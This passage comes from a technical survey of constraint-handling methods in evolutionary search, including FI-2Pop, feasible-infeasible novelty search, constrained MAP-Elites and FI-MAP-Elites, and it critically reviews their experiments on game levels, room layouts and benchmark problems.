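Kimbrough and colleagues tested these intuitions by tracing one run in detail. The test problem, called Yuan, is to minimize z, a function of three continuous and four yes-or-no variables. Nine constraints link the variables, and the published optimum is 4.5796.

After 5,000 generations, the best feasible solution had an objective value of 4.579588, which matches the published optimum to all four of its decimal places. The run was within about 0.5% of the optimum by generation 136. Since both populations produce offspring in every generation, the run took as much computation as 10,000 generations of an ordinary genetic algorithm.

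The infeasible population moved towards the boundary, as the argument predicts. Its mean summed violation was 0.28 over the first hundred generations and 0.013 over the last hundred, although it rose for a while in between. Infeasible parents had about three feasible children per generation, out of 50 offspring, throughout the run. In many generations, none of these children survived the first round of selection in the feasible population.

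The infeasible population can preserve a useful combination of values that the feasible population loses. In the optimum, the four yes-or-no variables have the values 1, 1, 0, 1. In one run, this combination first appeared in generation 20 in the feasible population, which then lost it. It appeared in the infeasible population in generation 26 and stayed there, in generally increasing numbers, for the rest of the run.

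The infeasible population's objective values also improved, with the median falling from 7.1 to 5.2, although the algorithm never selected infeasible solutions for them. Kimbrough and colleagues attribute this to migration. In each generation, five to seven infeasible offspring of feasible parents joined the infeasible population, and these resembled their parents. The two populations therefore became more alike, and the migrants added less variety late in the run than at first.

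Infeasible solutions can also inform the designer. In generation 236, the infeasible population contained a solution with a cost of 4.470, well below the optimum. It broke only one constraint, with a value of 4.87 against a limit of 4.64. Raising that limit to 4.87 would be worthwhile if the designer could do it for less than the 0.11 saved. The death penalty would have discarded this information.

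All of this comes from one run, which Kimbrough and colleagues call typical. They say the algorithm solves Yuan reliably whatever the random numbers, but they show no run on Yuan with the death penalty or a penalty function, so we can't conclude from the trace that the search succeeded because of the second population. Yuan is also a favourable case for the boundary argument. At the published optimum, increasing any of the three continuous variables would improve the objective value, but the constraints prevent all three from increasing. The run therefore doesn't test what happens when the optimum is in the interior of the feasible region, or when solutions near the boundary are deceptive.

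The no-free-lunch theorems are also an objection to any claim that one search method is generally better, because under them all black-box algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Kimbrough and colleagues prove that this result does not apply to problems that share one fixed set of constraints, but they add that nobody knows whether FI-2Pop beats random search on average even on those problems.

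### Four ways to search for different maps

Liapis and colleagues made the comparison that the Yuan trace lacks, though with a different kind of search. Novelty search has no objective and selects the solutions that differ most from the others. The novelty of a solution i is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$:

$$\rho(i) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} d(i, \mu_j).$$

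The neighbours can come from the current population or from a record of earlier solutions, so the search keeps moving away from what it has already produced. Liapis and colleagues set k to 20 and added the five most novel solutions of each generation to the record.

Their solutions were maps for a strategy game, made of passable tiles, impassable tiles, player bases and resources. The distance between two maps was the share of tiles that differ. A map was feasible if every base had an open path to every other base and to every resource. For infeasible maps, they measured the violation as

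$$v = \frac{u_b}{B(B-1)} + \frac{u_r}{R\,B},$$

where B is the number of bases, R is the number of resources, $u_b$ counts blocked connections between bases, and $u_r$ counts blocked connections between bases and resources. Suppose that a map has two connected bases and four resources, one of which is walled in. Two of the eight connections between bases and resources are blocked, so the violation is 0.25. The formula ignores how thick the wall is, so a resource behind one impassable tile counts the same as a resource behind five.

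The team compared four methods:

- Plain novelty search ignores the constraint and treats all maps alike.
- Minimal criteria novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley had proposed in 2010, sets the novelty of infeasible maps to zero and so applies the death penalty.
- Feasible-infeasible novelty search (FINS) keeps two populations. It selects feasible maps for novelty and infeasible maps for small violations.
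- Feasible-infeasible dual novelty search (FI2NS) also keeps two populations but selects for novelty in both.

Each run evolved 100 maps for 100 generations, and the team repeated every condition 50 times. They used maps of three sizes. Among a million random maps, 30,000 of the small ones were feasible, 852 of the medium ones and 10 of the large ones. They tried producing offspring by recombination, which combined parts of two maps and gave the result a 1% chance of mutation, and by mutation alone, which altered 5% to 20% of the tiles in a copy of one map.

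The table gives the results for large maps, with recombination before the slash and mutation alone after it. Diversity is the average distance between the feasible maps in the final population.

| Method | Runs that found a feasible map (of 50) | Generation of the first one | Feasible maps at the end | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain novelty search | 34 / 50 | 53.7 / 16.9 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
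| Death penalty | 7 / 50 | 43.3 / 20.4 | 85.9 / 31.8 | 0.176 / 0.540 |
| FINS | 50 / 50 | 8.5 / 6.2 | 48.9 / 16.1 | 0.361 / 0.544 |
| FI2NS | 30 / 50 | 60.5 / 17.1 | 44.1 / 15.2 | 0.293 / 0.523 |

With recombination, FINS was the only method that always found a feasible map, and it took fewer than nine generations on average. The death penalty succeeded in 7 of 50 runs. A run produces about 10,000 maps, and 10,000 random maps would include a feasible one roughly 10% of the time, so the death penalty did little better than random sampling. On medium maps, recombination under the death penalty did worse than random sampling. It failed in 7 of 50 runs, although 10,000 random medium maps would almost certainly include a feasible one.

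A second population was not enough for success on large maps. FI2NS had one but found a feasible map in only 30 runs, fewer than plain novelty search. It selected infeasible maps for novelty, and a novel map need not be close to a playable one. The advantage of FINS came from its violation score, which identified the infeasible maps that were nearly connected.

Plain novelty search found a feasible map in 34 runs but rarely kept it, because it did not favor feasible maps over infeasible ones. Some runs lost the map in the next generation.

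### The effect of mutation

With mutation alone, every method, including the death penalty, found a feasible large map in all 50 runs. Under the death penalty, while every map in the population is infeasible, all have a novelty of zero and any can become a parent, so the population drifts at random. With mutation, this drift evidently reached the feasible region quite easily. The earlier advantage of FINS in finding feasible maps shrank to a lead of about 14 generations over the death penalty.

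The differences in diversity almost disappeared too. On large maps, FINS reached 0.544 and the death penalty 0.540, and the death penalty ended with twice as many feasible maps. On medium maps, the figures were 0.577 and 0.567. If a designer wants many different playable maps and can wait 20 generations for the first, these results give little reason to maintain a second population.

With recombination, the second population did increase diversity. On medium maps, FI2NS reached a diversity score of 0.481, compared with 0.418 for FINS and 0.299 for the death penalty. Liapis and colleagues suspect that FI2NS did best because its infeasible population spreads widely and so reaches separate parts of the feasible region. The infeasible population in FINS moves toward the nearest edge of that region. On large maps, FINS scored higher than FI2NS, 0.361 to 0.293, probably because it found its first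 feasible map some 50 generations earlier and had more time to diversify.

An experiment with seeded populations supports this explanation. The team put one feasible, hand-made map into each initial population, so no method had to find a first feasible map. With recombination on large maps, FI2NS then reached a diversity of 0.431, compared with 0.360 for FINS and 0.274 for the death penalty. The seed improved FI2NS a lot but did not help FINS. With mutation alone, the death penalty scored slightly higher (0.490) than both two-population methods (0.472 and 0.467).

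The comparison between recombination and mutation depends partly on how Liapis and colleagues measured diversity. They counted differing tiles, and mutation changes tiles directly, so the high diversity under mutation is partly a result of the measure. They say that other distance measures might give different results. The number of runs that found a feasible map depends less directly on this choice, although the methods that select infeasible maps for novelty also use distance to guide the search.

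### Starving the feasible population

A second population uses evaluations that could have gone to feasible solutions. In the original FI-2Pop, each population produces 50 offspring per generation. Liapis and colleagues instead fixed the total at 100 maps, and by default each population would produce as many offspring as it had members. If a run had just found its first feasible map, that map would produce one offspring and the infeasible maps would produce 99.

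To prevent this, they used an offspring boost. Whenever the feasible population is smaller than the infeasible one, it still produces half of all offspring. The results above for FINS and FI2NS include the boost. Without it, FI2NS with recombination ended with an average of 1.2 feasible large maps instead of 44.1. The boost increased the number of feasible maps in all 12 comparisons and their diversity in 10.

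Under mutation alone, FINS without the boost ended with 2.8 feasible large maps and a diversity of 0.410, clearly below the death penalty's 0.540. FINS was the best method at finding feasible maps, but when it didn't reserve enough offspring for the feasible population, it produced less diversity than rejecting infeasible maps.

Very small populations cause a similar problem. Across all their experiments, Liapis and colleagues found significantly higher diversity with FINS than with the death penalty in 28 of 42 cases. But with only 20 or 50 maps in total, FINS was significantly better in 1 of 12 cases, and FI2NS in 3. Splitting 20 maps into two groups leaves too few in either for an effective search.

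### When a second population pays

A separate infeasible population is worth keeping mainly when the search seldom produces feasible solutions by chance. How often it does so depends as much on how it generates candidates as on the constraint. With the same 16-by-16 maps and the same connectivity rule, feasible solutions were hard to produce by recombination but fairly easy to produce by mutation. The share of random solutions that are feasible is therefore a poor guide on its own. A designer would learn more from a short trial run with the death penalty, which shows how soon the first feasible solution appears and how many follow.

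The violation score also has to measure how far a solution is from being feasible. FINS used a graded score, in which a map with one resource walled in counted as closer to feasible than a map with ten. With a yes-or-no check, all infeasible solutions score the same, so selecting for small violations is the same as selecting at random. The infeasible population still preserves genetic material, but selection doesn't guide it towards feasibility.

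If feasible solutions are already plentiful, the only remaining reason to keep infeasible ones is that the optimum may lie on the boundary of the feasible region, and the evidence for this benefit is weaker. The novelty experiments had no objective, so they had no optimum on a boundary. The Yuan run had an objective but no comparison. A designer who has a feasible starting point and a large feasible region might reasonably begin with the death penalty and add a second population if the results all look alike.

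Speed can still be the deciding factor. Liapis and colleagues use FINS in Sentient Sketchbook, a design tool that suggests alternative maps while a person draws one. The suggestions have to be playable and appear almost at once, so finding feasible maps a few generations earlier matters more than it would in an overnight run.

### Choosing infeasible solutions for more than feasibility

FI-2Pop does not use the objective when it selects infeasible solutions. Kimbrough and colleagues consider this a strength because it leaves the infeasible population free to explore. However, among infeasible solutions with the same violation, those that would produce excellent children have no advantage over those that would produce mediocre ones.

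Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros (2022), in *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation*, tried to correct this when generating spaceships for the building game Space Engineers. A ship was feasible if its blocks did not overlap and it had all the required parts, such as a cockpit and thrusters. The team recorded how often each infeasible ship produced feasible children and how good those children were. They then trained a small neural network to take a ship and predict the quality of its children, weighted by the chance that a child would be feasible. This prediction replaced the constraint violation as the infeasible ship's fitness.

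Over 20 runs of 50 generations, training a network during the search raised the best ship's average score by about 3%, from 2.89 with standard FI-2Pop to 2.97. Gallotta and colleagues note that the method works better where infeasible parents often have feasible children, because the network has more examples to learn from. It is therefore least suited to problems where feasible solutions are very rare, which are the ones where FI-2Pop has the clearest advantage.

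Recent work on constrained optimisation with several objectives goes further and uses the objectives directly. If a bridge should be both light and stiff, no single design is best, so the algorithm looks for all the feasible designs that no other feasible design beats. A design beats another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. *Decoupling Constraints from Two Directions for Evolutionary Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents DCF2D, an algorithm for such problems. Beside its main population, DCF2D keeps a list of mainly infeasible solutions that would be improvements if the constraints allowed them. Each beats at least one member of the main population, and no member beats it.

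DCF2D uses the list to identify which constraints are hindering the search. For each constraint that the listed solutions break, it starts an extra population a quarter the size of the main one. This population first searches for the best solutions that meet that constraint, ignoring the others. If it finds none, it approaches the feasible region from the infeasible side instead. When there are more infeasible candidates than the list can hold, DCF2D keeps those with the worse objective values, because they tend to lie closer to the feasible region.

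DCF2D had the best average rank of nine algorithms on 87 benchmark problems and 28 engineering problems, at 2.73 against 3.87 for the runner-up. It lost to a competitor on at least three of the seven benchmark suites. In one of these, many constraints apply to the design variables and have no simple relation to the objectives, which Sun and colleagues think makes their list less useful. Playability constraints on game levels are arguably of this kind, so the overall ranking may be a poor guide to how well the method would work there.

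DCF2D also drops its extra populations once it has used 90% of its evaluations. A version that kept them until the end had an average rank of 5.33, the worst of all the variants tested, against 2.95 for the standard version. The team's explanation is that the extra populations kept sending clustered solutions into the main population, which made it less evenly spread. Kimbrough and colleagues had welcomed a steady flow of migrants throughout the run, but in this setting late migration made the results worse.

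RCCMO, a second algorithm with the same lead author, gives each constraint its own two populations, one for each direction of search. In *Ranking Constraints via Topological Dual-Directional Search in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) rank the constraints by their effect on the best feasible solutions and skip those that appear irrelevant. They report better results than seven other algorithms on 63 benchmark and 29 real-world problems.

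The case for treating constraints separately also applies to FI-2Pop. In an engineering problem, one constraint may limit stiffness, with values around a million, and another may limit how far a part bends, with values around a thousandth. If the violations are summed, bending barely affects the total. Selecting the infeasible population on that sum would reduce stiffness violations but neglect bending, even if bending were what kept the designs infeasible. Rescaling the constraints helps, but it brings back some of the guesswork about weights that FI-2Pop was meant to avoid.

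Other recent algorithms use a single population. *RDEx-CMOP* (2026) counts solutions as feasible if they violate the constraints by no more than a tolerance, which changes during the run. If there are enough of these to fill the population, it selects only among them. Otherwise, it keeps them all and fills the remaining places with the best infeasible solutions.

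## How are feasible and infeasible populations built into a MAP-Elites archive?

FI-2Pop keeps one feasible and one infeasible population for the whole search. In a MAP-Elites archive, solutions compete only within their own cell, so anyone combining the two methods has to decide where the infeasible solutions go. In *Talakat*, Khalifa, Lee and colleagues (2018) put both populations in every cell and called this constrained MAP-Elites. In *A General-Purpose Expressive Algorithm for Room-based Environments*, Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2022) instead kept two archives, one for each population, and called their algorithm FI-MAP-Elites.

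### Two populations in every cell

In constrained MAP-Elites, a solution's descriptor determines its cell, and the constraints determine which of the cell's two populations it joins. The two populations share a fixed number of places, 50 in the original study. Each generation has four steps:

1. The algorithm picks a cell at random and then a parent within it by rank selection, in which the chance of becoming a parent depends on a solution's place in the ranking. If it needs a second parent, it repeats this step.
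2. It creates a new solution by crossover (70% of the time) or mutation (30%). The parents stay where they are.
3. It evaluates the new solution and puts it in the matching cell and population.
4. After 100 new solutions, it trims every cell that holds more than 50. It removes the worst solutions first, starting with the infeasible population.

Khalifa and colleagues describe solutions as moving between cells and between populations, though parents stay in place and only their offspring land elsewhere. An infeasible parent in one cell can have a feasible child in another, so a cell may get its first feasible solution from infeasible parents several cells away.

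The trimming rule heavily favours feasible solutions. Suppose a cell with 50 places holds 30 feasible and 20 infeasible solutions, and one generation adds five feasible and three infeasible ones. The algorithm removes the eight worst infeasible solutions, which leaves 35 feasible and 15 infeasible. Once feasible solutions fill the cell, the algorithm removes every new infeasible solution at the end of the generation that produced it.

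This seems sensible if the archive keeps infeasible solutions to produce the first feasible ones, because the infeasible ones survive longest in cells where feasible solutions are rare. It fits less well with the argument that good solutions lie on the boundary of the feasible region. A cell with 50 mediocre feasible solutions has no room for an infeasible one just outside the boundary, even if it could have excellent offspring.

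Khalifa and colleagues don't explain how rank selection treats the two populations, whose scores measure different things. *Empowering Quality Diversity in Dungeon Design with Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (2019) adapts the algorithm for a design tool and removes this ambiguity by choosing parents for each population separately. This keeps FI-2Pop's rule that feasible solutions never breed with infeasible ones.

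### The bullet-hell experiment

Khalifa and colleagues developed the algorithm to generate levels for bullet-hell games, in which the player dodges a very large number of projectiles. Each level is a script in a small language, also called Talakat. The script defines spawners (invisible objects that release bullets or more spawners) and sets when an enemy, the boss, activates them. The boss loses one point of health per frame whatever the player does, and the player wins by surviving until the boss's health reaches zero. The search altered 11 lists of 23 whole numbers, which a grammar translated into a script.

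The team first tried plain MAP-Elites, but the results were not strong because spawners can release other spawners. If each one releases four more, ten rounds produce over a million. Some scripts created millions of spawners in a fraction of a second, which slowed the simulation so much that the search could not explore the space in a reasonable time.

They therefore set two constraints:

- The number of spawners must not exceed a fixed maximum.
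- At least 10 bullets must be on screen in more than half of the frames.

A feasible level's score depended only on how long an automated player survived in it, with a top score of 1 for surviving to the end. The second constraint excluded nearly empty levels, which would otherwise have scored perfectly because nothing in them could hit the player.

Neither constraint requires the level to be survivable. In most of the studies described so far, playability decided whether a level was feasible. Here it is the objective, so a level that kills the player halfway through is still feasible if it has enough bullets and not too many spawners. For level generation in general, Khalifa and colleagues recommend using playability as the score and putting everything else on the axes of the archive, because opinions differ about what makes a level good.

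The archive had three axes, each with 11 values from 0 to 10:

- Entropy measures how varied the player's inputs are. It rises with the number of times the player changes direction, stops or starts moving.
- Risk measures how many squares around the player contain bullets.
- Distribution measures how many squares of the whole screen contain at least one bullet.

This gives 1,331 cells with room for 66,550 levels in total.

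### Nine automated players

The automated player used A*, a search method that looks ahead through possible moves. It gave most weight to staying alive and less to moving towards parts of the screen with few bullets. The team limited its dexterity and strategy to imitate people of different skill. To limit dexterity, they forced it to repeat each action for a random number of frames, with a standard deviation of 10 frames for low dexterity, 6 for medium and 2 for high. To limit strategy, they gave it 40, 60 or 80 milliseconds of computing time per frame. They ran one search for each of the nine combinations, and each search started from 100 random levels and lasted 24 hours.

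Evaluating each level took longer with better players. The search ran for about 1,700 generations (170,000 new levels) when dexterity and strategy were both low, but only about 180 generations (18,000 levels) when both were high. Those 18,000 levels would have filled little more than a quarter of the places in the archive, so trimming can only have affected cells that became crowded.

Most of the initial levels were apparently unsurvivable, and the number of levels with a perfect score grew over the generations. The settings differed most clearly in entropy. Searches with a high-dexterity player found more survivable high-entropy levels than searches with a low-dexterity player. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the algorithm can find levels that a nimble player can complete but that are too demanding for a clumsy one. They estimate that levels with an entropy above 5 from the high-dexterity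 searches would probably be too hard for the low-dexterity player.

That conclusion may well be right, but the way the team measured entropy weakens the evidence for it. A low-dexterity player has to hold each action for longer, so it changes direction less often in any level. The same level would probably fall in a lower-entropy cell for this player, even if the player survives it. Rerunning the high-entropy levels with the low-dexterity player would have settled the question, but the team reports no such test.

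The other measures were less informative. Thinking time made no visible difference on any of the three axes, although it seemed to have some effect in the screenshots. One level from a high-strategy search, for example, starts empty and then floods the left side of the screen, so the player has to foresee this and move right in time. Risk did behave like a measure of difficulty, with far fewer survivable levels at a value of 3 than at 1, but its range was much the same for all players. Distribution showed no trend, as survivable levels were about as common with bullets all over the screen as with bullets in a small part of it.

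The search with medium dexterity and medium strategy produced far fewer high-scoring levels than the other eight, which is surprising for a setting in the middle of both ranges. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the population may have failed to mutate favourably, but say the exact cause is unknown. Each setting was run only once, so it is impossible to tell whether the setting or bad luck was responsible. The same doubt applies to any comparison between two individual settings, but it applies less to the dexterity result, which is based on three searches at each level of dexterity.

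### A score that is not a violation

FI-2Pop selects infeasible solutions for small violations. Khalifa and colleagues used a different score for infeasible levels:

$$\text{score}(x) = s(x) \cdot b_1(x),$$

where s(x) measures how long the player survives, scaled here so that 1 means to the end, and $b_1(x)$ is the share of frames that contain any bullets. The constraint, however, concerns $b_{10}(x)$, the share of frames with at least 10 bullets, which must exceed 0.5.

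The score can therefore rank infeasible levels in the wrong order. A level with one harmless bullet on screen throughout gets the top score of 1, although it never has 10 bullets on screen. A level with 10 bullets in 49% of its frames and none in the rest is almost feasible, but it scores at most 0.49.

The score also has no term for the number of spawners. Two scripts that keep bullets on screen all the time get the same score if the player survives equally long in both, even if one exceeds the spawner cap by 1 and the other by a million. Selection among infeasible levels therefore doesn't favour scripts with fewer spawners, although runaway scripts were the reason for adding constraints. It would have been simpler to stop the simulation and discard the script when it passed the cap, but Khalifa and colleagues do not report trying this.

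Including survival in the infeasible score has some merit. An infeasible level that the player survives is probably a better parent than one that kills the player at once, because its feasible children are more likely to be survivable. Gallotta and colleagues use a predicted score for infeasible spaceships with the same aim. They also tested it inside constrained MAP-Elites, which gives some idea of how much the infeasible score matters in an archive.

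Predicting the scores of infeasible spaceships made very little difference in the experiments by Gallotta and colleagues. They used a grid of 32 by 32 cells, with the proportions of the ship as axes. After 50 generations, averaged over 20 runs, the elites had a mean score of 1.295 and coverage of 6.2% with the standard infeasible score, compared with 1.296 and 5.8% with the best version of the predicted score. Picking parents from the cells with the highest scores instead of from random cells had a much larger effect, with the mean rising to 1.877 and coverage falling to 4.3%. Gallotta and colleagues tested this change only with their predicted scores, so their results don't show whether the prediction contributed to the gain.

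A plausible reason for the small effect is that selection starts with a random choice of cell. The infeasible score only ranks solutions within a cell, so a solution with an excellent score has no advantage over a poor one in another cell. In FI-2Pop, the same score ranks the entire infeasible population.

Khalifa and colleagues report no controlled comparison with plain MAP-Elites. They mention the failed first attempt but give no figures for it, and they tested neither a penalty nor the death penalty. Their nine searches show that constrained MAP-Elites can produce survivable levels with plenty of bullets, but not how much the infeasible populations contributed. Simply rejecting scripts that exceeded a spawner cap might have worked as well.

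### What the two constraints do not name

The constraints require bullets to be present, but don't require them to endanger the player. Ten slow bullets that stay in a corner far from the player satisfy the second constraint, just as ten that close in from all sides do. Just under half of the frames may be empty. No constraint requires the player to move or the bullets to form a pattern that a person could read.

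The constraints also don't measure how human players would perform. Even a handicapped A* player searches ahead through possible moves, so it may find a route that a person can't follow. The team wanted visually pleasing patterns too, but left this for future work because it was unclear how to measure it.

In this case, the axes measure some faults that the constraints don't catch. A level with ten bullets in a distant corner has low risk, and if the player never needs to move, it also has low entropy. The archive stores such a level in the cell that matches its risk and entropy, so a designer who wants dangerous levels can look in other cells. This only works for faults that an axis measures, so a level that people can't read could be in any cell.

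*The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark*, which has the same first author as the bullet-hell study, includes a later version of the task with four constraints. They still limit the spawners and require a minimum number of bullets, but they also cover how bullets spread over different parts of the screen, which was an axis of the archive in 2018. The new constraints were fairly easy to meet. The initial random levels already scored close to the maximum, and 200 generations of a genetic algorithm improved the best score by only about 6%. The paper warns that achieving a top score means solving only one formulation of a problem, and that the levels may not suit every human player.

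### Two archives

FI-MAP-Elites stores one solution per cell, as plain MAP-Elites does, but it has a feasible and an infeasible archive. In the feasible archive, the solution with the higher objective score keeps the cell. In the infeasible archive, the one closer to feasibility keeps it. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It selects the elite from a random filled cell, taking the feasible and the infeasible archive in turn. If one archive is empty, it uses the other.
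2. It mutates a copy of that elite and tests the result against the constraints.
3. It computes the descriptor and applies the usual replacement rule in the matching archive.

Selection alternates between the two archives, so if the infeasible archive holds 200 elites and the feasible archive holds 10, each feasible elite becomes a parent once in 20 iterations on average, and each infeasible elite once in 400. This alternation protects a small feasible archive much as the offspring boost does in the novelty-search experiments.

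Sfikas and colleagues tested the algorithm on layouts of connected rooms, such as a dungeon or a mansion. The designer draws a graph in which each node is a room with a required area and each line is a door between two rooms. The algorithm has to turn this graph into a floor plan by building rooms from small cells. The cells are squares, hexagons, or irregular polygons whose shapes evolve along with the layout (a Voronoi grid).

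A layout had to meet eight constraints. For example, all rooms in the graph must exist, each must form a single connected piece, doors must match the graph, and passages inside a room must be at least 0.5 units wide. Each room's area A also had to be close enough to the required area $A_p$. The team measured the error as

$$E_A = 1 - \frac{\min(A, A_p)}{\max(A, A_p)}$$

and required it to be below 0.4. A room of 6 units where the designer asked for 8 has an error of 0.25 and passes.

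The objective was the average of $1 - E_A$ over all rooms, so every feasible layout scored above 0.6. It rewards precision in a property the constraints already control and doesn't measure whether the layout is good to play in, so the variety of feasible layouts is the more informative result.

For infeasible layouts, the team scored each of the eight constraints between 0 and 1 and took the average, because preliminary tests suggested that the search needed more guidance than a count of satisfied constraints provides. Suppose a layout has ten passages and breaks only the width rule. If one passage is too narrow, the score for that rule is 0.9 and the average is 0.9875. If all ten are too narrow, the average is 0.875. A simple count would give seven out of eight, or 0.875, in both cases. The averaged score measures closeness to feasibility much more directly than the one in the bullet-hell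 study, although weighting the eight constraints equally is still a choice.

The axes of both archives were the compactness of the whole plan and the average compactness of its rooms. Compactness compares a shape's area with the square of its perimeter. An infeasible archive needs a descriptor that can be computed for broken designs, so the team gave any missing room a compactness of 0.

### How many layouts it found

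Sfikas and colleagues used 34 graphs with 4 to 10 rooms and tried each on all three grids. They ran each of the 102 combinations 10 times, with 524,288 evaluations per run and archives of 16 by 16 cells. The table shows averages for each grid.

| | Square | Hexagonal | Voronoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the feasible archive | 38% | 37% | 53% |
| Evaluations until the first feasible layout | 430 | 102 | 4,370 |
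| Runs with a feasible layout among the first 100 | 75% | 78% | 12% |

Feasible layouts were at first hardest to find on the Voronoi grid, but it reached the highest final coverage. Its flexible cells allow both nearly circular plans and long, branching ones. On the two fixed grids, coverage hardly rose after 250,000 evaluations, and most runs filled the same archive cells. The team reasonably takes this as a sign that the search had found nearly everything those grids allow. Coverage on the Voronoi grid was still rising when the runs ended.

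It is unclear how much the infeasible archive helped, because Sfikas and colleagues ran no version without it and do not report how many of the final feasible layouts had infeasible ancestors. On every grid, the first feasible layout appeared on average within the first 1% of the run. After that, the infeasible archive still supplied every second parent, which amounts to roughly 260,000 evaluations per run.

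Repair also made feasible offspring more likely. Each mutation first damaged the layout with one to three random operations, such as deleting a room or moving a wall, and then tried to repair it by restoring missing rooms, reconnecting separated ones and replacing doors. The repair did not always succeed. The initial random layouts also came from a procedure that tried to satisfy the graph. Because the operators favoured feasible layouts, the death penalty might have performed quite well on the square and hexagonal grids.

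### Comparing the two designs

Sfikas and colleagues describe FI-MAP-Elites as almost equivalent to a constrained MAP-Elites whose cells each hold at most one feasible and one infeasible solution. The table compares the algorithms as the two teams used them.

| | Constrained MAP-Elites | FI-MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|
| Places per cell | 50, shared by both populations | 1 feasible and 1 infeasible |
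| Choice of parent | random cell, then rank selection | archives in turn, then random cell |
| New solutions | crossover or mutation | mutation only |
| What can displace an infeasible solution | a better infeasible solution, or any feasible one when the cell is full | only an infeasible solution closer to feasibility |
| Descriptors and grid size | the same for both populations | can differ between the archives |

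FI-MAP-Elites needs far less memory. For the 1,331 cells of the bullet-hell study, it would store at most 2,662 levels instead of 66,550. The saving hardly matters in practice, because each level in that study is just 253 small numbers and a full archive would fit in any modern computer's memory. It could matter for very large solutions or archives with many more cells.

Selection pressure is a more important difference. FI-MAP-Elites discards the weaker of two solutions as soon as both fall in the same cell, and it chooses parents uniformly from the survivors in an archive. Constrained MAP-Elites keeps weak solutions until their cell is full, although rank selection gives them fewer offspring. If evaluations are scarce, a cell may never fill, and its weak solutions can then be chosen as parents throughout the run.

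Cells that hold several levels can preserve variety that would be lost if each held only one. Two levels with the same entropy, risk and distribution may have quite different scripts, and crossover between them can produce something new. Among infeasible levels, one may lack bullets while another has too many spawners. If a cell has room for only one infeasible level, the one rated closer to feasibility replaces the other, even if the discarded level would have produced better offspring.

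Constrained MAP-Elites gradually removes infeasible solutions from cells that fill up with feasible ones, but FI-MAP-Elites keeps using infeasible parents half of the time, however full the feasible archive becomes. This is wasteful if feasible solutions are plentiful and the boundary argument doesn't apply. Sfikas and colleagues note that more specialised selection methods could replace the strict alternation, but they did not test any.

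They also see an advantage in giving the two archives different descriptors or grid sizes. This could help where the usual descriptor means little for a broken design. For instance, unplayable levels could be sorted by the kind of fault they have and playable ones by style. The room study did not test this option. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2023) adapted the two archives for a tool in which a user steers the search through floor plans, but again used the same descriptors for both.

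Using the same axes also lets the designer see why a feasible cell is empty. If the matching infeasible cell holds a solution, the search has found designs with those features, but all of them break a constraint. If both cells are empty, the search has found no designs with those features. Constrained MAP-Elites gives the same information unless trimming has removed it, and trimming removes all infeasible solutions only from cells that are full of feasible ones. The 2019 dungeon study contains an example of this analysis. One corner cell had neither feasible nor infeasible rooms, so the search had found no room with the maximum value on both axes.

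No published test seems to compare the two designs. Researchers also still use simpler methods, such as the penalties in a single archive that Tung and colleagues used for their tabletop layouts in 2026. *A Markovian Framing of WaveFunctionCollapse for Procedurally Generating Aesthetically Complex Environments* (2025) includes both a search that subtracts violations from the score and FI-2Pop with two populations of equal size. Sfikas and colleagues have published their code, so a comparison on the room layouts would be fairly easy to set up. It should give every method the same number of evaluations and include a version that discards infeasible layouts, because neither the bullet-hell study nor the room study established that storing infeasible solutions improves the feasible ones.

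## Can constraint violations serve as the axes of the archive?

In the archives described so far, the axes measure features that the designer wants to vary, and constraints are handled separately. Fioravanzo and Iacca proposed using the constraints as axes. Each constraint gets its own axis, which measures how much a solution violates that constraint. Elites still compete on the objective alone, so the finished archive shows the best objective value found at each combination of violations.

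They had soft constraints in mind, where a small violation can be worth accepting, as with the near miss in the Yuan run. FI-2Pop found that solution by chance, whereas an archive with violation axes reserves a cell for it.

### Tolerance levels as cells

For a problem with m inequality constraints and p equality constraints, the descriptor is a list of violations:

$$b(x) = \bigl(\max(0, g_1(x)), \dots, \max(0, g_m(x)),\; |h_1(x)|, \dots, |h_p(x)|\bigr).$$

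The designer divides each axis at chosen tolerance levels. Fioravanzo and Iacca advise choosing these levels so that violations with the same practical meaning share a cell. If a gap 0.1 mm too wide makes no difference to a part but one 1 mm too wide does, a boundary should separate the two. The algorithm never adds the violations together, but the designer still has to think about units when setting the boundaries.

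In their experiments, every axis had five bins for the amount of violation: exactly 0, up to 0.0001, up to 0.01, up to 1, and above 1. Two constraints give 25 cells, and four give 625. A solution that meets an inequality constraint falls in the zero bin on that constraint's axis. For equality constraints, the first two bins count as feasible, because the benchmark allows an error of 0.0001.

When constraint violations are the axes and all the constraints are inequalities, every feasible solution belongs in the same cell, so the archive keeps only one of them. Designers who want many different feasible solutions have to add ordinary feature axes, which multiplies the number of cells. Three constraints with five bins each, combined with a modest 16-by-16 feature grid, would need 32,000 cells.

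### The CEC 2010 experiment

Fioravanzo and Iacca tested the idea on 18 minimisation problems (C1 to C18), each with up to four constraints, from a 2010 competition on constrained optimisation at the Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC). They ran each problem with 10 variables and 200,000 evaluations, and again with 30 variables and 600,000 evaluations. The first 2,000 evaluations of each run used random solutions.

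The experiments used three ways of producing offspring. Two used mutation alone, adding random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5 to about half of the variables. The third combined two parents by crossover and then mutated the result with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each method was tested on two problem sizes, giving six settings, each with 25 runs per problem. The table gives the share of runs that found at least one feasible solution, from the worst setting to the best.

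| Problems | Constraints | Runs with a feasible solution |
|---|---|---|
| C1, C7, C8, C14, C15 | inequalities only | 100% |
| C13 | inequalities only | 0% |
| C18 | at least one equality | 80–100% |
| C17 | at least one equality | 36–64% |
| C2 | at least one equality | 24–52% |
| C9, C10 | at least one equality | 0–48% |
| C16 | at least one equality | 0–16% |
| C3, C4, C5, C6, C11, C12 | at least one equality | 0% |

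On the six problems in the last row, 900 runs produced no feasible solution. The two exceptions to the general pattern suggest that the size of the feasible region matters more than the type of constraint. C13 has only inequalities but a feasible region with a volume of approximately zero, while C18 has an equality constraint and a feasible volume above zero.

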